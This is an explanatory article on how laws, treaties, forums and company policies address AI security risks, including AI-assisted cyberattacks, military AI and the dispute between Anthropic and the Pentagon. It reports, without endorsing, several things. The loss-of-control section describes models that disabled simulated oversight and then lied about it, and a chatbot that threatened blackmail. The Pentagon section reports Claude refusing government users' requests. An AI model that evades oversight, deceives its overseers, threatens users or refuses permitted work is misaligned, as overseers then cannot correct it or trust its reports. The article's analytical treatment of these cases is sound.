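# Legal and risk-management frameworks for the security risks of AI

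## The security risks of AI and the kinds of rules that address them

Legal and risk-management frameworks for the security risks of AI are the rules, promises and procedures that governments and companies use to try to keep AI from causing or worsening large-scale harm. The harm may come from a deliberate attack, war, an accident, or a system that people can no longer control. Some frameworks are laws, and others are public promises between states or policies that AI developers write for themselves.

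Much of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text and code or operating a computer. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability available at the time, so a frontier model from two years ago is an ordinary one today.

Developers make such a model by running very large amounts of data through a network of simple processing units. Each time the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths are numbers called *model weights*, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, points out that nobody can recall such an "open-weight" model after release, and that users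 can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

*Compute* is the computing power needed to train and run a model. The word can refer to the specialised chips and the infrastructure around them, or to the amount of calculation they perform, which is what legal compute thresholds measure. Rule-makers are drawn to compute because chips are expensive physical objects that an inspector can count, unlike model weights, which are a file that a thief can copy.

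A technology is *dual-use* if it serves both civilian and military purposes, or both protection and attack. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the attackers who exploit them. Nearly every restriction on AI therefore burdens someone with a legitimate use for it.

### Four kinds of risk

**Misuse by attackers.** On 22 October 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, detected what its spokesperson called an "AI-generated" cyber campaign against it. The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days (Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026). Investigators found no sign of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission did not name the attackers, their motive or their tool. Politico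 reported that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified the tool as Artex, a free hacking platform released in July 2026 that directs commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), this was the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the EU had reported.

**Military use.** Armed forces use AI in two ways that matter most for the law. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. In a frequently cited case from Libya, a United Nations panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating opponents in 2020 with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack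 drone that can strike without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say whether the drone had chosen its own targets or killed anyone. Outsiders can rarely tell from wreckage whether a person or the weapon chose the target, so any rule that depends on this distinction will be hard to apply.

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) summarises the views that governments sent to the UN secretary-general in 2025. The governments expected AI to bring greater speed, better precision and fewer errors than humans make. They also feared less time for targeting decisions, loss of human control over force, and unintended escalation, above all where AI supports decisions to use force.

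**Accident and loss of control.** AI systems already behave in ways that neither their developers nor their users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", though no harm followed. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so.

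Loss of control is a much more severe risk, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require systems that are able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed with the access to do damage. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked these abilities, but that judgement is now a year old. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that their models had entered outside companies' real systems during tests. These accidents had real victims but were still far from an irrecoverable loss of control.

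**Escalation and racing between states.** In a crisis, AI systems that act quickly leave leaders less time to find out whether an apparent attack is real. In peacetime, a government that expects its rival to deploy AI early has a reason to deploy its own before testing is complete, or to refuse limits that the rival might ignore.

A UN vote shows how rivalry between states can make rules harder to agree on. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The United States had supported the previous year's resolution, and Bruun and colleagues attribute its shift partly to the change of administration and partly to increased geopolitical tension. The vote is weak evidence of an arms race, since governments also object to particular wording. The evidence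 that AI causes escalation is even weaker. It consists mainly of warnings and reasoning about how a crisis might unfold, and doesn't include a well-documented case in which AI was the cause.

These categories overlap. A state that uses an AI tool to attack another state's power grid misuses AI and risks escalation, and if the tool spreads further than its operators intended, that is also an accident. The division is still useful because the rules for each category have to change the conduct of different people, whether criminals, commanders, developers or heads of government.

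### How much AI-assisted attack there is

Cyberattacks provide the best evidence of scale, because AI companies and security agencies both watch for them. At the end of 2025, AI was helping attackers, but nobody had reported a real attack that it carried out alone from start to finish. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI in their operations, and that underground markets sold ready-made AI tools to people with little skill. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found, without human help, 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions.

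Official warnings grew more urgent during 2026. On 22 June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint statement, which Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) calls rare. In it, the agencies said they expected advanced models to raise cyber risk over the coming months.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents that involved "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct AI agents to try to break into a system. These programs were originally designed for red teaming, in which organisations test their defences by attacking them. Attackers pair them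 with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run in large numbers.

In the same statement, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, although the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier. The main change is that attacks are cheaper and faster. Martin also reports the FBI's warning about Artex. The FBI had seen some intrusions move from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Organisations that used to have weeks to install a fix may now have only hours.

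The "marked" rise has no figure attached, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. Only three weeks earlier, at the launch of the NCSC's annual review, officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws but said that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements can both be true, because attackers may be using AI mainly on old, unrepaired flaws while the newly found ones go unexploited, but together they don't establish a measured trend. Bengio and colleagues had already noted that incident reports rarely allow anyone to say with confidence that AI caused an increase, and that better detection can look like more attacks.

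It is also unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the end. David Chismon, an NCSC chief technology officer and a co-author of the November statement, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. The agency's annual review gives the "structural advantage" to defenders, who own the systems under attack and can change them. These views differ mainly in their time horizon, and the second depends on defenders investing. The British government has begun to invest, allocating £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. A pilot that used frontier models to examine the government's own networks found hundreds of potential security problems.

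The models' ability, at least, is still rising. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find a way in that the designers had not prepared. Success on a practice range doesn't translate directly into success against a defended network. But it suggests that the NCSC's remark a week earlier, that attackers had gained no new capability, described only the autumn of 2026 and is a poor basis for a rule meant to last ten years.

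### Managing a risk and forbidding an act

In risk management, an organisation identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe it would be, reduces the risk, and monitors what happens. It then repeats these steps using what it has learned. One example is the risk that a frontier model helps someone build a biological weapon.

A developer identifies the danger by describing a path to harm, such as an untrained person using a model to make a pathogen. Estimating the risk is harder. Researchers can test a model's knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But a novice also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, so researchers run "uplift studies", which compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. The early studies found little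 or no effect, but a more recent one, using models without the relevant safeguards, found substantial assistance. All of them must use harmless substitute tasks, because a realistic experiment could itself break the law on biological weapons.

Developers can take the third step, reducing the risk, without a settled estimate of it. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their models would help a novice, so they added filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can add a second barrier by screening orders. In the fourth step, developers watch for misuse, collect incident reports and test again as models and attackers improve.

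A legal rule that permits or forbids sets out in advance what is allowed, so a court or another state can later judge whether someone broke it. Many governments favour banning autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, and setting limits and requirements for the rest. Under such a ban, a commander cannot argue that the forbidden weapon was, on balance, a small risk. Risk management, by contrast, always leaves some risk in place, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable. A company that manages the risks of its own product has a financial interest in that decision.

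Drawing a fixed line requires knowing where to put it, and states have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons without agreeing on a definition. Bengio and colleagues describe the wider difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. A risk-management cycle is better suited to uncertainty because each round can correct the last, but its results depend on the quality of its estimates. Experts disagree about whether loss of control is possible at all, so for that risk the estimation step produces very little that a regulator could hold anyone to.

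A law can combine the two approaches by requiring developers to run the cycle and penalizing those that don't, without prescribing their conclusions.

### Five instruments

Both kinds of rules are applied through five main instruments, which differ in who writes them and whom they bind.

- A *treaty* creates legal duties for the states that join it; the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states discuss autonomous weapons, is one.
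- A *political declaration* is a public commitment by states that creates no legal duty, such as the US-led declaration of 2023 on the responsible military use of AI.
- *National or EU law* binds people, companies and public bodies within its reach, and authorities and courts can enforce it, as with the EU's AI Act.
- A *technical standard* sets out how to build, test or manage a system, and an organisation follows it by choice unless a law or contract requires it.
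- A *company safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them; twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

The five categories overlap. For example, most risk management for frontier models began as voluntary company practice, and by early 2026 a few jurisdictions had started to write parts of it into law.

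## Choosing a legal form and a forum

Before deciding what an AI rule should require, its designers have to decide whether it will be binding, how many states it needs, and whether one institution or several will run it. These choices conflict with each other. Strict agreements usually attract few members, so an agreement that every state can accept usually requires little of them.

### Hard law and soft law

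International lawyers call binding instruments such as treaties *hard law*, and non-binding ones such as political declarations and voluntary standards *soft law*. The distinction is not always clear, since some treaties contain duties too vague to breach.

The main argument for hard law is that it makes commitments more credible. Negotiators agree on a treaty's text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it, usually with its parliament's consent. The treaty takes effect only after a set number of states have ratified it. This process is slow, but a government that has won a vote at home and changed its own laws has shown more commitment than one that has endorsed a summit statement. The next government is also bound by the treaty. If a state breaks it, the states it has injured can demand that it stop and make amends, and in some cases can suspend their own obligations in return.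 These features matter most between rivals, because a government that will limit its military AI only if its rival does the same gains little from a promise the rival can drop overnight. However, many treaties have no court or inspectors, so their obligations may go unenforced.

Soft law, such as a non-binding declaration, can be agreed faster than a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, so progress will have to start with non-binding agreements, whose norms international organisations can adopt later. Governments join these agreements more readily because they can leave without breaking the law, and they can revise the text at the next meeting without sending it back to dozens of parliaments. In the United States, a treaty needs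 the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the literature review *International AI Institutions* notes a trend in US policy towards non-binding agreements instead.

Soft norms can still change behaviour. The review's more successful examples include the guidelines on recombinant DNA that scientists drew up at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders for synthetic DNA. But both depended on fairly small professional groups with their own reasons to comply. Competing armed forces rarely have such reasons, so these successes are poor evidence that voluntary limits on weapons would work.

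The case for hard law suggests judging an instrument by its force and its checkability, since a duty deters nobody if breaches go unnoticed. The case for soft law adds speed of revision and the participation of the leading powers. Coverage is a separate matter, because an instrument can do well on everything else and still leave out the danger in question. That makes five criteria:

- *Coverage* is the range of risks, actors and uses that the instrument reaches. A rule for civilian AI doesn't touch an army's targeting software.
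- *Force* depends on whether the duty is a legal one and on what happens to a party that breaks it.
- *Speed of revision* is the time the parties need to change the rule when the technology changes.
- *Checkability* is an outsider's ability to tell whether a party complies. Nobody can check a promise to "promote trustworthy AI", but an inspector could check a duty to report every training run above a certain size.
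- *Participation of the leading powers* means that the states with the most advanced developers have joined.

An international agreement can have many members and still lack the states that matter most. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that in July 2026 a UN scientific panel put the US share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. An agreement among all the other states would cover about a tenth of that computing power. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that no broader consensus on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree.

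The panel also found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months. At that pace it would double three to six times in two years, and collecting ratifications for a treaty can easily take that long.

### Institutional models

*International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new international bodies into seven models. Four of these models come up most often in debates about security.

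A *scientific panel* gives governments a shared account of the evidence. The usual template is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research but doesn't tell governments what to do. Critics cited in the review doubt that this template suits AI. Almost two decades of multilateral climate assessments preceded the IPCC, and climate scientists had rich data, whereas much of the evidence about AI belongs to companies that restrict access to it. On questions where researchers disagree deeply, such as loss of control, a panel may only show that they disagree.

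A *standards body* writes technical rules that states adopt. The International Civil Aviation Organization does this for air travel, and states have an incentive to follow its standards because their airlines want to land in other countries. An AI equivalent could make access to foreign markets depend on safety testing. It would first need an agreed way to measure a model's safety, and it would have little influence over a military system that nobody intends to sell abroad.

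An *inspection agency* checks what states have declared. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI called for a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. IAEA inspectors track nuclear material, and the agency also helps its members use nuclear technology peacefully, which gives them a reason to accept inspection. An important difference, according to Kerry and colleagues, is that nuclear energy never had AI's breadth of uses. A uranium enrichment plant has few possible purposes, while a data centre can train a dangerous model one month and serve hospitals the next. An AI agency would have to check what the machines were doing as well as count them, and states would be more reluctant to allow that.

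In a *joint laboratory*, states pool money and researchers, as European governments do at CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Members would have less reason to race one another if they did the riskiest work together. But they would have to share technology they now guard from each other, and a single store of model weights would attract thieves. The laboratory also would not constrain outside developers unless its members restricted them separately.

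Governments can also forgo a new body and rely on domestic rules with effects abroad, such as export controls on chips, or apply and adapt the treaties and organisations they already have. The review warns that people who model AI institutions on organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how strongly states now prefer to extend existing arrangements.

### One agency or many overlapping bodies

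Enthusiasm for a single agency faded within a year of the OpenAI founders' proposal, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper. The paper instead predicts a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the rest. Climate policy already works this way, with separate treaties, scientific bodies, funds and city networks. For AI, the complex would have to build scientific understanding, set standards, share benefits and promote collective security.

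The Carnegie Endowment gives three reasons to favour this arrangement. Different institutions can work on different problems at once. Each can choose its own members, so a small group of capable states can go ahead where a universal body would stall. Cooperation can also begin without a treaty or a formal organisation. Kerry and colleagues compare the arrangement to the internet, which has no central governing body and routes traffic around failures. They see duplicated efforts as natural experiments, some of which will fail while others do better than expected.

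Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, reach the opposite conclusion. Their report for the China-based World Internet Conference treats fragmentation as a danger in itself. They argue that AI's effects cross borders, so no country can escape them or constrain them on its own. They want a global system with the United Nations at its centre, clear responsibilities and enough authority to act.

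The Carnegie Endowment paper concedes that when no institution is in charge, gaps and contradictions can build up and governments become harder to hold to account. A state that dislikes one forum can also move to another or create its own. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning, because disputes among the major powers left its governance extremely fragmented.

Whether overlap helps or hurts depends on the task. If several bodies study a danger or fund access to AI, one success is enough and duplication wastes only money and time. But if ten countries forbid the release of a dangerous model's weights and an eleventh allows it, people everywhere can download them. Overlapping bodies therefore suit science, standards and development aid much better than containment. The internet analogy supports this, since Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that engineers had to retrofit security to the internet.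 A central agency would do better at containment only if the United States and China both joined it, and a network would also need both countries.

### How existing forums score

Four international efforts on civilian AI come closest to a general framework: the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, the series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated.

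| Forum | Coverage | Force | Speed of revision | Checkability | Leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Wide range of AI issues | None | Yearly reports; one more Dialogue session | No duties to check | US attends at working level |
| AI summits | Frontier risks at first, later mostly benefits | Political promises | At each summit | Low, except for some company pledges | China signed in Paris, the US did not |
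| Council of Europe convention | Human rights, democracy and rule of law; not defence | Binding once in force | Slow | Depends mainly on parties' own reports | US signed in 2024, China has not |
| WAICO | Civilian AI, mainly development | Treaty, but few concrete duties | Yearly council meetings | No inspection role | China in, US out |

**The United Nations.** The General Assembly set the terms for both UN bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary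 report on AI governance*, 2026).

The panel made no policy recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, its chairs argued that making them would politicise its evidence. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies of this kind need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and decline if they lose the balance between them. But because the report makes no recommendations, a government can praise it without changing anything.

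The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states together with companies and civil society. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts 163 national delegations, fewer than 193 but still far more than any AI summit has drawn. The meeting produced a summary by its chairs, not a negotiated agreement. The recurring themes CADE lists are unequal access to AI, capacity in poorer countries, human rights, children and cooperation, and they do not include cyberattacks or loss of control.

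A survey before the meeting helps explain why. In more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. So governments, which could accept binding duties on safety, gave it lower priority than most other groups did. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, doubts that these UN initiatives can produce hard law and notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a general AI treaty.

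**The summits.** In November 2023, 28 countries, including China, met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed to commission an expert report on AI safety, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to write safety frameworks for their most advanced models. Companies have since published frameworks that outsiders can check their conduct against, and these frameworks are the best evidence that the summits changed anyone's conduct.

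The agenda then moved away from security. France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI *Action* Summit and emphasised public benefit, access and sustainability. Bruun and colleagues recount that Bengio had no place on the official programme to present the safety report, and that companies had no clear occasion to account for their Seoul promises. People who had long thought the focus on extreme risks too narrow welcomed the change. The African Union, the EU and 62 states, including China, signed the final declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government, which had started the series, cited concerns about national security and "global governance". India took over as host in February 2026 with an AI *Impact* Summit. Because each host can change the agenda, the summits can adapt quickly, but they provide no means of holding participants to earlier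 promises.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the most prominent binding AI treaty, its Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. Its secretary general called the convention "an open treaty with a potentially global reach", as reported in JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). In August 2026, however, Magliveras found that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it, so it bound no state. Even in force, it would help little against attacks or war, since it protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law and excludes national defence.

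Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. They included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most members of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam attended a further signing on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In November the ministry counted 38 founders, according to a blog post, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026).

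The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first to ratify. Magliveras sees a risk in the low threshold. The organisation's council needs two-thirds of its members present, and if they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With three members, two states could act in the name of a world organisation. If there were 29 members and 20 attended and voted, 14 votes would be enough.

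Magliveras also thinks WAICO might one day issue binding rules without a further treaty, though that seems a long way off given the functions he lists. It is meant to match supply with demand for AI, build capacity, align national strategies and technical standards, and support open-source development, all in the civilian domain. None of these functions involves inspections or penalties, and a member can withdraw with a year's notice. Experts at a private discussion in July 2026, which Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming the speakers, called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" and noted that it had no Western members. They also thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than by diplomacy. WAICO matters for security mainly because it could become an alternative centre for writing standards.

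### The US objection and the replies

In September 2025, US representatives told the UN Security Council that centralised control and global governance of AI would stifle innovation and empower authoritarian uses of the technology. The next day the United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue.

The objection does not fit the UN's current bodies. The Panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue exists for discussion, so neither controls anything. The objection applies better to an IAEA-style regulator, and many advocates of international cooperation share the US conclusion about that model. Kerry and colleagues call consolidation premature and ill-suited to a technology that changes so fast. The claim about innovation remains untested because no central regime exists.

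The worry about authoritarian governments is better founded. The Carnegie Endowment describes China's model of internet governance as complete state control with extensive censorship, and China now has its own organisation where it can promote AI standards. But this isn't reason enough for the United States to stay away, because where decisions need consensus, a government can block a bad rule only if it takes part. Magliveras argues that newcomers have been encouraged to take over the UN's role by its failure to regulate AI, and a US absence makes that easier.

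In practice, US officials object more to central authority than to cooperation. The government sent a White House adviser to the Geneva Dialogue, where the adviser spoke in favor of adoption and economic growth. It also leads Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, which had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Small coalitions like this can move quickly, but several experts in the July discussion questioned what Pax Silica offers without a public roadmap. Some feared that it and WAICO would together entrench the division into two camps. The Carnegie Endowment had similarly warned in 2024 that rival powers might build competing institutions.

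One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks. The group doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. An agreement on such a problem would be narrow, but it would include the two states that hold most of the computing power, and its terms could be specific enough to check.

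## Deciding which military and civilian uses a rule covers

The UN's scientific panel, the Council of Europe's AI convention, China's WAICO and the EU's AI Act all leave out defence.

### Where civilian rules stop

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, not the user, so it also covers a private contractor that runs a system solely for an army. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, deals with dual-use systems. A company that markets a system for both military and civilian purposes has to comply with the Act. If an army adopts a system sold for civilian purposes, the Act does not cover the army's use. If a police force uses a military system, even temporarily, it has to make sure that the system complies.

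Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention excludes national defence without conditions, in line with the organisation's 1949 statute, which keeps defence out of its remit. Governments also need not apply the convention when they use AI to protect national security, but they accept that such use must respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions.

The UN General Assembly limited both the Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI. Bruun and colleagues describe "a clear separation" within the UN, with military AI left to other forums.

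Sovereignty is one reason for these exclusions. The EU treaties leave national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, so EU legislators had little power to include it. Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Civilian AI rules rely on documentation, incident reports and inspectors, and an army that filed such documents with a market regulator would reveal its systems' weaknesses to more people. Armed forces are also subject to international humanitarian law, which lets soldiers attack enemy combatants but requires them to distinguish combatants from civilians and to hold back when the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Product-safety law is based on the idea that a product shouldn't hurt its users or bystanders, so it is poorly suited to weapons. Finally, fewer countries would probably sign a treaty that covered their defence ministries.

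These are good reasons for having separate military rules, but they don't justify having no rules, which is the result in some areas. International humanitarian law contains nothing like a civilian developer's duty to test and document a model before selling it. Peacetime intelligence work mostly falls outside that law and is subject to national surveillance laws that often predate today's AI. The need for secrecy is a reason to use inspectors with security clearances, rather than to have no inspectors.

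The strongest objection to separating military from civilian uses is that armies and civilians now buy the same product. The line between military and civilian goods was fairly easy to draw when armies used specially built equipment, but a user can switch a general-purpose model from civilian to military use by typing a different request.

### One model in three jobs

Suppose a company sells a language model in the EU, and a member state's defence ministry buys it to draft letters and summarise meetings. The AI Act's duties on developers apply because the company put the model on the civilian market, and data protection law covers the personal details in the letters. It is less clear whether the Act covers the ministry's own use, though the answer matters little for such a low-risk task. A letter about a soldier's pension, for example, could count as ordinary administration or as part of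 running an army.

If an EU country's military intelligence service uses an AI model to search intercepted messages and work out who is in contact with whom, the AI Act does not cover that use. The Council of Europe's AI convention, once in force, would not oblige the government to apply it to that use either. The service would still be subject to national surveillance law, the European Convention on Human Rights and the supplier's terms of use. If detectives ran the same search with the same model in an ordinary criminal investigation, the AI Act would apply.

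When a war begins, the service passes its summaries to a targeting team, which asks the model to propose buildings to strike. An officer approves or rejects each proposal. The model is now part of a decision-support system, and international humanitarian law governs the attacks. That law requires the state and its commanders to do what they can to verify that a target is military. The developer still has duties under the AI Act for the model it sells to civilians, but the Act does not require anyone to measure how often the model mistakes a school for a barracks.

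None of these civilian rules requires the ministry to tell the developer or a regulator that the purpose has changed. The supplier's terms of use are the only AI-specific rule that could apply to all three uses of the model. A 2026 dispute in the United States tested how effective such terms are.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the federal judge Rita Lin, is the most detailed account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, under a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans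 and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began negotiating over a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

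Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the Northern District of California, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop them. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence contracts. Hegseth warned that the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile because they treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

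Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, accused the company of seeking "an operational veto". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft of that contract.

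Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. One, a 2010 law, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

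The courts disagreed from the start. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing military procurement during an active conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

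On 27 August, Judge Lin of the Northern District of California decided nearly all of Anthropic's case there in the company's favour. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Lin also found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under the 2010 law, which targets covert sabotage, not suppliers that openly insist on contract terms. The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After unrebutted evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software vendors could do the same if they wanted to.

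On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks government users requested. A disagreement over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

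The rulings are compatible on whom the definitions cover. "Any person" in the 2018 definition is broader than "an adversary" in the 2010 one, so Anthropic could meet the 2018 definition but not the 2010 one. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on motive, because the same officials made both designations at the same time and over the same dispute.

The judges also gave different weight to the same kind of evidence. Lin's order describes how Claude refused requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation in a conversation with a software vendor, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These incidents are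 weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything, but better evidence that the Pentagon couldn't be sure how the model or the company would respond in a new situation.

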